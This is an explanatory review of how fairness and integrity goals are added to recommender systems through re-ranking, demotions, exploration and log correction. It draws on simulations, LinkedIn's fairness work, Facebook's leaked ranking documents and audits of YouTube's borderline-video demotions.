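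A second rule equalised the expected connections from each list instead of exposure. The majority then received 65.4% of the new connections that came from being suggested, almost exactly its share of the membership. But when the researchers counted both people in each connection, the majority's share was 68.7%. Minority members had an average of 2.6 more connections than they did with no rule.

To explain these results, Akpinar and colleagues analyse a simpler model in which new members join one at a time and each connects to one existing member. They prove that, under equal exposure, the minority's share of all connections settles at a value that does not depend on the starting network and usually differs from its share of the members. Suppose the minority is 35% of members, and everyone accepts a suggestion from their own group with probability 0.7 and from the other group with probability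 0.3. In the long run, the minority has 32.2% of the connections without equal exposure and 33.3% with it, which closes about two fifths of the gap to 35%.

This study doesn't test retraining, so it can't show that a model learns to counteract a re-ranker. The formula for scoring possible connections stayed the same, and only its inputs changed, such as the size of a member's network and the number of shared connections. The scores still changed with the data, which shows that freezing the model would not stop the feedback loop. The rule kept exposure close to its target on average, so the growing gap in network size reflects the choice of target more than any weakening of the rule's effect.

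### Whether re-ranking is to blame

None of these simulations tests a jointly trained model in the same loop as a re-ranker. They show that a fairness goal enforced by a re-ranker can fail over time, but not that joint training would have prevented the failure.

A controlled test would start four copies of a service from the same data: one unmodified, one with a re-ranker, one with a joint objective and one with both. The re-ranker and the joint objective would give providers the same exposure in the first round, and the same simulated or real users would respond to each copy. After each retraining, the researchers would measure the final lists and the model's ranking with the re-ranker switched off, to find out whether retraining had moved that ranking toward the exposure goal or away from it.

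FADE, which addresses fairness to users, and FairAgent, which addresses new items, are suitable candidates for the joint method. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* lists both as methods that update a model while enforcing fairness constraints. Of the 24 studies in that review, 54% measured only performance, so they can't show whether a provider's gain lasted, and 17% measured only fairness.

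The review's count of 17 studies that changed the training is also slightly too high for this comparison. The review includes the study by Akpinar and colleagues because that study adds a constraint to an optimisation. But the constraint acts on the ranking after the scores have been calculated, so the method is re-ranking by the usual definition.

Joint training may have an advantage over time if it improves the embeddings of under-exposed items. Singh and Joachims's simulation suggests it can when the training data are good enough. But the same errors in the log affect joint training too. If the model counts unseen songs as disliked, the fairness term pushes their scores up while the prediction loss pushes them down, and a fixed λ may not balance the two.

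### Cumulative targets

The simplest remedy for unequal totals is to base each round's target on the exposure each provider has already received. If an artist should get 100 units per round and has received 260 after three rounds, the total should reach 400 after the fourth, so the next target is 140. An artist who has already received 350 gets a target of 50.

Mansoury and Mobasher use division instead of subtraction. Their target for an item is

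equal share of this round's places / total exposure so far

rounded down to a whole number. In their simulation, this made cumulative exposure more equal than the original re-ranker did, made each round slightly fairer as well, and showed more of the catalogue over time. NDCG stayed close to that of the original re-ranker. Read literally, though, the formula gives a target of zero to any item whose total exposure exceeds its equal share of one round. Most recommended films would pass that point early in a simulation of 600 rounds, so anyone using the formula would probably have to rescale it.

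Cumulative targets can also create problems. If a service counts exposure since it was founded, an artist who was famous ten years ago might get almost no exposure today, and an artist neglected for a year might suddenly appear on every list. Counting only the last few weeks would limit both effects. A total can also hide unfair individual lists, which is why LinkedIn applied its targets to each recruiter's search.

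### Controllers

A controller adjusts the strength of the re-ranker according to its results. Like a thermostat, it measures the gap between the target and the actual value and responds more strongly when the gap is larger. In one common form,

final score = base score + gain × (provider's accumulated shortfall in exposure)

where the gain is a number that sets how quickly the system reacts.

In the constructed example, a controller with a target of 30% would raise B's boost from 1 to 2 and hold it there, because a boost of 2 exactly offsets the halved click rate. If users clicked B's items as often as everyone else's, the boost would return to 1 and the re-ranker would no longer change the results. Engineers could also see from the size of the boost how strongly the base model pushes results away from the goal, which a floor can hide.

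De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, argue for treating fairness this way in general. They distinguish fairness at each step from fairness over time and warn that a fix designed for one moment may fail, because the feedback that caused the disparity continues. They prefer to include fairness in a long-term objective rather than impose it as a strict rule on every decision. Strict rules can sharply reduce engagement in the short term, while a more balanced platform may keep more of its creators and users. Their argument holds even if the base model is accurate, since perfect predictions would still concentrate attention at the top of the list.

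A controller with a high gain can make exposure swing above and below the target, while one with a low gain can take months to correct a shortfall. If users strongly dislike the promoted items, a controller without a maximum boost will keep boosting them, making recommendations worse, until exposure reaches the target.

### Exploration

When the base model underrates items because few people have seen them, the service can show them to more people and find out. LTP-MMF adds this kind of exploration to P-MMF, the re-ranker that tracks an adjustment for each provider. It ranks items by

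predicted click rate − provider's adjustment + exploration bonus

The bonus is larger when the model is less certain about the user or the item, and shrinks as evidence accumulates. A simplified version might use 0.1/√n, where n is the number of times the service has shown the item. Two songs with a click rate of 20% would then score 0.232 after ten showings and 0.203 after 1,000. The song with fewer showings gets the place, and the resulting clicks make its estimate more reliable.

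Xu and colleagues compared LTP-MMF with several re-rankers in simulated loops on four datasets. The table shows results for Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses. It lists the worst-off provider's exposure as a fraction of a ceiling set slightly above that provider's share of the catalogue. FairCo is a controller of the kind described above.

| Method | Click rate, 5 places | Worst-off provider, 5 places | Click rate, 20 places | Worst-off provider, 20 places |
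|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPFair | 0.625 | 0.071 | 0.709 | 0.109 |
| FairCo | 0.569 | 0.271 | 0.606 | 0.283 |
| P-MMF | 0.581 | 0.225 | 0.648 | 0.390 |
| LTP-MMF | 0.621 | 0.386 | 0.704 | 0.327 |

With five places in the list, exploration gave the worst-off provider 72% more exposure than P-MMF did, and users clicked more. With 20 places, users still clicked more, but the worst-off provider got less exposure than under P-MMF. This fits the explanation that short lists cause the most trouble. A service that shows 20 items at a time gathers evidence on more of the catalogue even without deliberate exploration.

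On two Amazon datasets, LTP-MMF's combined score for clicks and fairness was only 0.6% to 1.6% higher than P-MMF's. The researchers had removed providers with fewer than five items, along with items with no brand name, which eliminated 51% of providers in one dataset and 61% in the other. Small providers are the most likely to go unseen, so the tests may understate the value of exploration for them. But the click rates came from a model trained on past behaviour, and real users might respond differently.

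Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far LTP-MMF falls short of the best possible result. The overall bound they state is of order N ln N, where N is the number of users. This grows faster than N, although they describe the bound as growing more slowly than N, which would mean that the average shortfall per user shrinks over time. Their separate bounds for accuracy and fairness do support that description if the number of users served between retrainings grows with N, for example as about √N.

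Exploration makes recommendations worse for some users in the short term. Akpinar and colleagues note that collecting unbiased data usually means showing people random recommendations, which harms their experience. A service can limit the harm by randomising only a small part of its traffic, as Google did when it collected pairs of items for its joint objective. Exploration can't help providers whose items users actually like less. It would give the model an accurate estimate of B's lower click rate, but the operator would still have to decide how much exposure B should get.

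### Correcting the log for exposure

The service can also correct its data before retraining the model. In the earlier example, 900 of 1,000 listeners were shown a hit and the other 100 were shown a newcomer's song, and the log contained 450 plays of the hit and 50 of the newcomer's song. Dividing each count by the probability that a listener was shown the song gives 450/0.9 = 500 and 50/0.1 = 500, so the retrained model would learn that listeners like the two songs equally. The same correction would prevent provider B's downward spiral, because the model would learn the same click rate for B however little exposure B had received.

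The probabilities must describe what users saw after re-ranking, so engineers have to log the final lists and not just the base model's scores. The probabilities are easier to get if the re-ranker chooses at random, as in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, because it then produces them itself. A fixed rule such as "B's best song always takes third place" makes the probability of seeing most songs either 0 or 1, and songs with a probability of 0 have no plays to correct.

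Small probabilities also make the correction less reliable. If one listener in a hundred sees a song, the correction counts each play a hundred times, including accidental plays. Capping the weights, as Wang and Joachims do, limits this problem but brings back some of the original bias. Exploration helps by keeping the probabilities from getting too small. Xu and colleagues add that existing corrections of this kind don't account for feedback loops or fairness goals, so a service would still need to choose a target and check after each retraining that its final lists meet it.

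## Demotions on engagement-ranked feeds at Facebook and YouTube

An added layer can also fail without retraining if its adjustments are too small relative to the scores it acts on. Facebook employees found in 2019 that the company's demotions, which halved the scores of suspect posts, had left some of those posts at the top of people's feeds.

Outsiders know about this because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave a large set of internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and to Congress in 2021. YouTube has had no leak on that scale, so evidence about its demotions comes mostly from company statements and from outside researchers who collected its recommendations.

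### How Facebook scored and demoted posts

Facebook (2021) describes its ranking system in a post on its engineering blog. An average user has more than 1,000 posts available each day. The system first runs integrity checks, which determine whether any measures against harmful or low-quality content apply to each post. A light ranker then picks about 500 posts, and larger neural networks predict how likely the user is to like, comment on or share each one. The main score is a weighted sum of those predictions:

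V = w₁ · Y₁ + w₂ · Y₂ + … + w_k · Y_k

where each Y is a prediction and each w is the weight of that type of response. A final re-ranking pass varies the types of content.

In 2018 Facebook chose its ranking weights to promote what it called meaningful social interactions (MSI), saying it wanted to show people more from friends and family and less from media and brands. According to Arvind Narayanan's 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like, and comments were in the same category as reshares. The formula also adjusted the score for how close the user was to the poster. According to Nieman Lab's 2021 summary of a Washington Post report on the leaked documents, emoji reactions such as "love" and "angry" counted five times as much as a like.

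Suppose a user has a 30% chance of liking a cousin's holiday photo, a 2% chance of giving it a "love" reaction, a 3% chance of commenting and a 0.5% chance of resharing it. If we leave out closeness, the photo scores 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.90 + 0.15 = 1.45. The same user has a 5% chance of liking a political rumour, a 10% chance of giving it an "angry" reaction, a 3.5% chance of commenting and a 5% chance of resharing it, so the rumour scores 0.05 + 0.50 + 1.05 + 1.50 = 3.10. The rumour ranks above the photo, even though the user is six times as likely to like the photo.

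Facebook's integrity teams, which worked on harmful content, could demote the rumour by multiplying its score by a set factor. In the example, a factor of 0.5 lowers the score to 1.55, still just above the photo's.

### Halving a score of a billion

In the leaked documents, typical posts scored a few hundred, but a few scored as high as a billion. Nieman Lab explains that halving a bad post's score usually pushed it far down people's feeds, but a post that scored a billion would still rank first after the cut. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote, using "civic," the company's term for political and social content.

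Bringing a score of a billion down to a typical 300 takes about 22 halvings, because 21 leave 477 and 22 leave 238. A single multiplier would have to be about 0.0000003 to do the same.

The published weights don't explain such a high score. With the 2018 weights, a post that the user was certain to like, react to, comment on and reshare would score 1 + 5 + 30 + 30 = 66. That is 6,600 times the score of a post with a 1% chance of a like, whereas a billion is about three million times a typical score. Some other part of the formula probably widened the range of scores. One candidate is a term for "downstream" interactions, which estimated how much response a post would get after the user reshared it. Unlike a probability, such an estimate has no fixed maximum.

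The posts that were hardest to demote were also more likely to need demotion. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collect evidence from leaked documents and a workshop with staff of seven platforms. They cite a 2019 Facebook analysis in which posts with higher predicted engagement were much more likely to be low quality by the company's own scoring. In a 2020 analysis, users rated posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% to 2%, as "bad for the world" more often than average.

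Even a mild demotion can greatly reduce the reach of a post with an ordinary score, because it also reduces the number of people who pass the post on. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay includes a simulation of a post that would normally reach most of a network. The post's reach barely changed when each user was 10% less likely to see it, but fell tenfold when each user was 20% less likely to see it.

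The effect of a demotion depends on the size of the multiplier and on how close the post is to the threshold for continued spread, which is one new viewer per viewer. Suppose each person who sees a post leads 1.2 others to see it, on average. A 10% reduction lowers this to 1.08, so the post keeps spreading. A 20% reduction lowers it to 0.96, so the post stops spreading after about 25 viewers for each person who saw it first.

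### What a cap or a rank limit would have changed

Facebook could have limited the score before halving it, or limited the post's position directly. Suppose a feed has nine ordinary posts with scores of 900, 700, 600, 450, 380, 350, 300, 250 and 200, plus one suspect post. The table shows where the suspect post would appear.

| Rule for the suspect post | Original score of 800 | Original score of a billion |
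|---|---|---|
| No demotion | 2nd | 1st |
| Halve the score | 5th | 1st |
| Cap the score at 1,000, then halve it | 5th | 4th |
| Never place it above 8th | 8th | 8th |

A stronger multiplier would not have solved the problem. Moving the billion-point post out of first place would require a multiplier below 0.0000009, which would also send a suspect post with a score of 800 to the bottom of the feed. Taking the square root of the score, which halves its logarithm, would be no better. The billion-point post would score about 31,600 and stay first, while the 800-point post would score 28 and fall to last.

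The cap works because it removes extreme scores before the multiplier is applied. If Facebook had capped every post, it would have lost the order among the most popular ones, since a friend's wedding and a mildly amusing video might both score exactly 1,000. Capping only suspect posts avoids this, but any suspect post with a capped score of 500 could outrank many ordinary posts on a quiet day.

A rank limit, like a quota, would keep working if engineers changed the weights or multiplied every score by ten. It would also treat all flagged posts the same, as a quota does, so a post that a classifier wrongly flagged would drop to eighth place. The operator could soften this by making the limit depend on the classifier's confidence, for example third place for a post that is probably harmless and twentieth for one that is almost certainly harmful.

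Position limits also don't fix mistakes in deciding what to demote. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* lists an internal warning from 2021 that some demotions were less accurate than they should have been, partly because the system relied on web addresses. It also lists concerns, from another document, that demotions and other restrictions fell disproportionately on posts about Palestine. More effective demotions would have made these errors more harmful.

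### Changing the weights instead

Facebook also changed the formula that produced the scores. In 2020 it cut the weight on reshares from 30 to 1.5, and it eventually set the weight on the angry reaction to zero. In the earlier example, with the other weights unchanged, these two changes reverse the order of the posts without anyone having to identify the rumour as suspect:

| Rule | Holiday photo | Rumour |
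|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 1.45 | 3.10 |
| Original weights, with the rumour's score halved | 1.45 | 1.55 |
| Reshare weight cut to 1.5 | 1.31 | 1.68 |
| Reshare weight cut to 1.5 and angry weight set to zero | 1.31 | 1.18 |

These changes altered the objective that the feed maximised without joint training. The neural networks still predicted the same reactions, and engineers changed only how much each prediction counted. The comparison at Facebook is therefore between correcting a score and redefining it, using the same trained models.

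Facebook made a more targeted change to the downstream term, replacing it for civic and health posts, according to a 2020 document in the list by Cameron and colleagues. In a later internal note, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a team working on the risk of violence proposed removing the term for all posts in countries it considered at risk. The existing change relied on a classifier that missed many civic posts in those countries.

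The team planned to compare this with two demotions. One would slow posts that were spreading quickly from person to person, and the other would demote posts at least two reshares away from the original. The test would cover 4% of users for a month in most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States. The team considered the three measures easier to defend because none requires judging a post's content.

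The note credits the removal of the downstream term with "proven effects on misinformation" but gives no figure. Other changes at Facebook have somewhat better evidence, mostly through Cunningham and colleagues:

| Change | Effect on content | Effect on use of Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Angry reaction's weight set to zero | Less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence | No change in activity |
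| Downstream term removed for civic and health posts | Less misinformation | Not reported |
| Term added for whether users would call a political post worth their time | 12% fewer views of misinformation in a 15-day test | Not reported |
| Term added for whether users would dislike a post | 8–10% less viral inflammatory content | Not reported |
| Strong demotion of posts predicted to be "bad for the world" | Less objectionable content | People opened the app less often |

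The last row comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which also reports that Facebook then deployed a weaker version. Removing the angry reaction is the clearest success, because it reduced several types of harmful content with no measured harm to the company. But the published accounts don't give the size of the reductions, and no experiment compared the change with a properly scaled demotion.

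Facebook spokesperson Dani Lever told the Washington Post, when asked about the angry reaction, that the company was still studying which content creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, so that it could reduce its distribution, which is another demotion. Facebook also defended the 2018 formula in a memo that anticipated the press coverage, arguing that the evidence did not support the idea that social media was the main cause of political polarisation.

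Changing a weight can have side effects that demoting specific posts would not. Narayanan points out that comments kept their high weight after Facebook cut the reshare weight, so posts that provoked arguments may have done even better. He thinks it quite possible that the fix backfired, though the leaked documents don't establish whether it did.

Facebook went further in 2021 and removed the weight on predicted comments and shares for civic posts. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2023 that the company's wider effort to play down politics had mixed results. Views of publishers that Facebook considered high quality fell more than views of less trusted ones, and complaints about misinformation rose. Ranking by those predictions had apparently promoted good political journalism along with bad.

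Reducing reshares may also change what people see without changing their opinions. *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions*, one of the 2020 election studies in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, removed reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months. Those users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about the news, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Most of their friends still had reshares in their feeds, so the study can't rule out larger effects from removing reshares for everyone.

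### The effect of demotions on use

A demotion can reduce engagement in a short test without reducing it in the long run. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in its ranking formula. After a month, this group was more active than other users on most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, the group was less active, according to a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

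YouTube saw a similar reversal when it lowered the ranking scores of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group that didn't get the change.

Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A team that did this with either change would have seen only the initial loss of engagement. Both examples rely on internal company data reported in other publications, and the two-year result has no published size. They therefore don't show that demotions usually make up for that loss, but they do suggest that a short test is a poor way to find out.

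When researchers replaced Facebook's ranked feed with a chronological one for some users in 2020, the share of posts those users saw from untrustworthy sources rose by 70%. The chronological feed dropped both the engagement predictions and many of the quality terms, so the experiment measured the ranking as a whole and can't isolate the effect of demotions. But predicted engagement tends to favour low-quality posts, so the quality terms were probably reducing the share from untrustworthy sources. Demotions may therefore have worked on posts with ordinary scores, even though they failed on posts with extreme ones.

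Removing posts altogether does not guarantee less engagement with harmful material either. In *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues studied Facebook's removal of vaccine misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic. Facebook removed some antivaccine and some provaccine content, but overall engagement with antivaccine content did not fall.

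### The ranking failure of 2021 and 2022

Halving a billion-point score worked as programmed, but the design was flawed. In October 2021, Facebook's demotions also began to malfunction. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022) describes an internal report on what the company's engineers called a "massive ranking failure".

The engineers first noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. Fact-checkers had reviewed posts from accounts that repeatedly shared misinformation, but the system distributed these posts instead of demoting them. Views of these accounts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the problem on 11 March 2022.

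The internal report estimated that the failure exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". This is an upper estimate of how much viewing the fault could have affected, not the share of posts people saw that were harmful. The 30% increase applies only to the repeat offenders.

That second figure also gives a rough idea of how strong the demotions normally were. If they had stopped completely at the peak of the surge, the 30% rise in views means they had been reducing these accounts' views by about 23%, since 1 − 1/1.3 ≈ 0.23. If they had only partly failed, the normal reduction was larger.

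Joe Osborne, a spokesperson for Facebook's parent company, Meta, confirmed the incident. He said the company had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, which coincided with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics", and had traced them to a software bug. Internal documents dated the bug to 2019, but it had no noticeable effect until October 2021. Osborne said the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on the company's metrics and did not affect the removal of posts that broke the rules.

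*Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022) reports that Osborne also said only a very small number of posts are eligible for demotion. Osborne gave no supporting data, and Meta didn't say how many posts had escaped demotion or how many extra views they received, so outsiders can't judge whether "small" was fair.

A layer that adds a goal after the model is particularly at risk of failing unnoticed, because the feed keeps working without it. Facebook's group of users with fewer quality terms suggests a way to detect such failures. If a service keeps a small random group without demotions, users in that group should see more suspect posts than other users do. If the two figures converge, the demotions have probably stopped working, even if total views of suspect posts haven't changed enough for anyone to notice.

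### YouTube's borderline videos

YouTube announced on 25 January 2019 that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatant falsehoods about events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. The change applied to less than 1% of videos and at first only in the United States. People could still find these videos through search, and YouTube could still recommend them to the channels' subscribers.

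YouTube used human evaluators' ratings of videos to train the systems that generate recommendations. It didn't specify in the announcement whether it demoted the final score separately, added new training targets or did both. YouTube's results are therefore evidence that a platform can reduce recommendations of a type of content, but not evidence for either re-ranking or joint training.

In June 2019, YouTube said that views of these videos from recommendations had fallen by more than half in the United States. In December, it said that their watch time from recommendations to non-subscribers had fallen by an average of 70% after more than 30 changes. It didn't publish the data or a list of the videos it counted.

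Marc Faddoul, Guillaume Chaslot (who had previously worked on YouTube's recommendations) and Hany Farid checked the claim in *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020). The researchers started from more than a thousand popular news and information channels and collected more than eight million recommendations over 15 months, beginning in October 2018, from the list of suggested videos beside the one playing. They trained a classifier to estimate how likely each suggested video was to promote a conspiracy theory.

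Conspiracy videos became much less common in the recommendations during the first half of 2019, which broadly fits YouTube's account. They then rebounded, and by early 2020 they were only about 40% less common than at the time of the announcement. The decline varied by subject. Flat-earth videos and others of the kind YouTube had named almost disappeared, while other conspiracy theories continued to appear regularly.

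The two figures are compatible because the researchers' 40% is a drop in recommendations and YouTube's 70% is a drop in watch time. If YouTube recommended conspiracy videos 40% less often, and people watched each recommended video for half as long on average, total watch time would fall by 70%, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. YouTube and the researchers also defined the content differently and measured the change over different periods.

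The researchers ran the audit without logging in, so they could not observe what YouTube showed people with a history of watching conspiracy videos. Their classifier also made mistakes, which matter more when conspiracy videos are rare. The audit doesn't establish what caused the rebound. YouTube might have weakened the demotion, uploaders might have learned to avoid it, or the supply of conspiracy videos on subjects the demotion didn't cover might have grown. Retraining might also have eroded the demotion's effect, but the audit offers no direct evidence of this.

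Later research measured what logged-in people saw. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020. YouTube rarely recommended videos from alternative and extremist channels to people who did not subscribe to them, and most views came from a small group who already held resentful attitudes. One would expect this pattern from a demotion that exempts subscribers, but the study has no data from before 2019, so it can't show that the demotion caused it.

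In 2021, YouTube said that borderline videos watched through its recommendations made up well below 1% of viewing. YouTube said in 2017 that people watched a billion hours a day, and at that volume each tenth of a percentage point is a million hours a day.

### Decisions to switch a layer off

Companies also end demotions on purpose. Accountable Tech's *Facebook Election Backsliding*, a campaign group's collection of criticisms, cites a December 2020 New York Times report that Facebook had reversed a change, made after the US presidential election, that boosted news from authoritative sources. The company described the change as temporary. In 2022, Samidh Chakrabarti, who had led Facebook's civic integrity work, objected that Meta's plans for the next elections mentioned no temporary ranking changes. He argued that such changes mattered much more than any specific content rule.

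Facebook had also let users adjust part of the layer. A setting that Meta calls "Reduce" controls how strongly the system demotes low-quality or problematic content in a user's own feed. A company can easily offer this choice when the demotion is a separate multiplier, because it needs only a different number for each user. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms at most a few per cent of users change any ranking setting, so most people probably left this one alone.

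Meta announced a much larger change on 7 January 2025. It said it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, stop demoting posts that fact-checkers had rated false, and remove the related user setting. Community Notes, in which users add context to one another's posts, would replace the programme. Meta later confirmed that a note would not reduce a post's distribution. The American programme ended in April 2025, but Meta was still running its programmes in other countries then.

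The same announcement covered demotions that did not involve fact-checkers. Meta said it had been demoting too many posts based on predictions that they might break the rules. It would remove most of those demotions and require more confidence for the rest. Meta had decided that it no longer wanted the reduction in distribution, or that the mistakes outweighed it, so neither change implies that the demotions had failed to reduce distribution.

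YouTube has instead relaxed its rules on removal. In June 2023 it stopped removing false claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 US election, and in September 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, told Congress that creators banned under old rules on elections and COVID-19 could apply to return. Neither announcement ended the demotion of borderline videos. If anything, YouTube now relies more on demotion, because videos it would once have deleted can become candidates for recommendation.

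In January 2025, Meta reversed a change to its ranking objective in the same announcement that ended its fact-check demotions. Since 2021, the company had reduced political content by giving some predicted reactions less weight in the score itself, rather than applying a multiplier afterward, and by recommending fewer political groups. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) places these steps in a longer series of changes to how Facebook treats news. In the announcement, Meta said it would again rank civic posts from people and pages that users follow more like any other posts, using signals such as likes and views.

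## Why companies add goals as separate layers

A company can add, change or remove a separate layer without retraining its model. Engineers who have explained why they chose this design talk mostly about that convenience and about who is responsible for what, and less about accuracy.

### Changing one part of an entangled system

Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) describe in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* why engineers at Google found trained models hard to change in isolation. A model combines all its inputs, so if the values of one input shift, the weights on all the others may shift too. Adding an input, sampling the data differently or changing a training setting can have the same effect. They call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

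A new term in the training objective is a change of this kind. If a music service adds one to help newcomers, its jazz recommendations may also change, because both depend on the same embeddings. Other systems may use the model's scores too, for example to choose songs for a weekly email, and the model's owners may not know about them. The team would need to test all these effects before launch. If it adds a re-ranker to the home page instead, the email still gets the old scores.

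When a re-ranker launches, it directly affects only the lists it re-orders. Engineers can turn it on for 1% of users, measure the result and turn it off again while the same model keeps running. The re-ranker eventually affects the model too, because users' responses to the re-ranked lists enter the training data.

A simple correction can also be quick to compute. In a simulation, Nandy and colleagues learned LinkedIn's equal-opportunity correction from five million recorded recommendations in nine seconds on a laptop, after spending seven seconds estimating the effect of position. They suggest that a service could keep updating the correction between retrainings as users' behaviour changes. They also say that many joint methods don't scale well to very large datasets.

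### LinkedIn's reasons

Geyik and colleagues chose re-ranking for LinkedIn's recruiter search partly because it works with any model. The company can keep the re-ranker when it replaces the model and can reuse it in similar products. Engineers can also build it as a standalone service, with few changes to the existing system.

Their other reason is that business rules can change the results after the model runs. For example, a rule might remove candidates who already work at the recruiter's company. Suppose a jointly trained model returns five women and five men, and three of the women already work there. The rule leaves two women among seven candidates. A re-ranker that runs after the rule can add more women from the candidate set, but the model can't because it has already run.

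Geyik and colleagues also found it harder to remove bias inside the model. Other features can reveal a person's gender even if the model doesn't receive it, and both the models and the features keep changing. But they say the re-ranker, which they describe as a "fail-safe", can complement joint training.

In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) argue for dividing responsibility for fairness between models and product design. LinkedIn expects its models to treat groups equally, which means that members with the same score should get positive responses at the same rate, whatever their group. It uses product design to try to make outcomes more equal, for example by telling recruiters that women are under-represented in a search, reserving part of the screen for under-represented people, or re-ranking.

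The company keeps interventions separate from the model because the engineers who train it may not know enough about the product and its users to decide how far to favour a group. An intervention inside the model would also have to change as laws and social expectations change, and it could have unintended effects if nobody monitored the model properly.

Even for equal treatment, LinkedIn generally prefers post-processing when it has to use demographic data, because engineers can see what the correction does. Its example is "People Also Viewed", which recommends other profiles to someone looking at a member's page. Women had better outcomes than men with the same score, so the model was underrating women. The table shows the gap between men and women in tests on recorded data.

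| Change | Gap |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| Add a broad set of other member features | 13.1% |
| Add gender as a feature | 2.8% |
| Correct the scores separately for each gender | 0% |

In a live test, the correction narrowed the gap and increased clicks and other actions on profiles by 2%. The engineers also checked whether greater visibility exposed women to more unwanted contact. Women accepted connection requests 15% more often, replied to messages 2% less often and reported unwanted requests slightly less often.

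This is good evidence for the correction but weaker evidence against joint training. Matching each group's scores to its actual outcomes closes this gap almost by definition. LinkedIn also tested joint methods, but Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues report only the conclusion that post-processing with gender data was by far the most effective. The correction fixed an error in the scores, so it is not surprising that engagement rose. A goal that conflicts with what users want may not raise engagement.

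### Fairness teams that arrive late

The order in which teams work also favours adding goals late. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people who build recommenders at seven technology companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. All said their company had a team for fairness or responsible AI, but that team typically gave its first feedback after the model had shipped and begun testing with real users. By then the engineers had chosen the data and the training objective.

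Most of the 11 participants said they could decide whether to follow the fairness team's advice. One said their team would normally just remove a single feature if asked, but a change requiring a lot of work would need a broader discussion. All 11 spent more than half their time building and validating models, and 10% or less on fairness. Another was wary of using published fairness methods on a live system, because a large drop in performance would be "a disaster".

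These conditions suit a small addition that engineers can quickly undo. But Yan and colleagues did not compare re-ranking with joint training, and removing a feature normally requires retraining the model. The interviews therefore support a preference for small changes, but they support a preference for separate layers only indirectly.

The participants' experience with legal teams suggests that late involvement can be avoided. Lawyers joined at the start, when engineers asked for data, and gave clear answers that the engineers followed. A fairness team with the same authority and timing could ask for a new training objective before engineers built the model.

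The sample is small, and people who care about fairness may have been more willing to take part. Yan and colleagues interviewed nobody from the fairness or legal teams, whose accounts might differ. The interviews date from 2022, before the main duties of the EU's Digital Services Act applied and before companies reported replacing several stages with one generative model. Yan and colleagues claim only that these problems exist, not that they are common.

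Other interview studies of practitioners describe similar constraints. Holstein, Madaio and colleagues (2023) held interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners at 17 companies, who had to do extra work to overcome friction between people in different roles. *RecSys Fairness Metrics* (2022) concludes that researchers have proposed dozens of fairness measures but given companies too little help in choosing one that suits their circumstances.

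Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025) interviewed 21 fairness experts from universities and industry for *Pragmatic Fairness*. The experts had to balance competing interests, often lacked power or access, and needed other people's support, so they settled for satisfactory outcomes instead of ideal ones. Smith's dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable* (2025), defends this kind of incremental progress because nobody can fully achieve fairness. A team that can't change how a model is trained may still be able to adjust its output, so a separate layer is often the satisfactory option. Neither study measures how often companies choose one.

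### When another team owns engagement

A team that owns a layer may still need permission to use it. Bloomberg News' *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content* (2021), based on documents that Frances Haugen disclosed, reports that Facebook's integrity team faced high barriers to launching new measures and had to explain any potential effect on growth and engagement.

One proposal would have demoted "deep reshares", posts that reach a user through someone who isn't a friend or follower of the original poster. The team estimated that this could significantly reduce misinformation. Haugen said Facebook didn't adopt the proposal because it would have reduced the amount of content on the platform. Joe Osborne, a company spokesman, said Facebook did demote such posts, but only rarely, because the measure also affected harmless posts.

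Haugen also said that proposals tended to be dropped if they couldn't show results within three to six months. Such a deadline works against measures whose drawbacks appear before their benefits. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, for example, watch time fell before it recovered.

The integrity team also had to satisfy the staff who dealt with politicians. According to an internal document from December 2020, the public policy team commonly vetoed launches that would significantly harm "politically sensitive actors". Osborne replied that Facebook's content rules team also consulted other parts of the company, including engineering, civil rights and safety. In December 2020, Facebook also disbanded the civic integrity team and moved its work into a larger group.

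Even approved demotions could be too weak, as they were against the posts that scored a billion. An internal report on this problem from October 2019 raised the concern that the feed was becoming "an arms race", with different teams writing code that worked at cross purposes.

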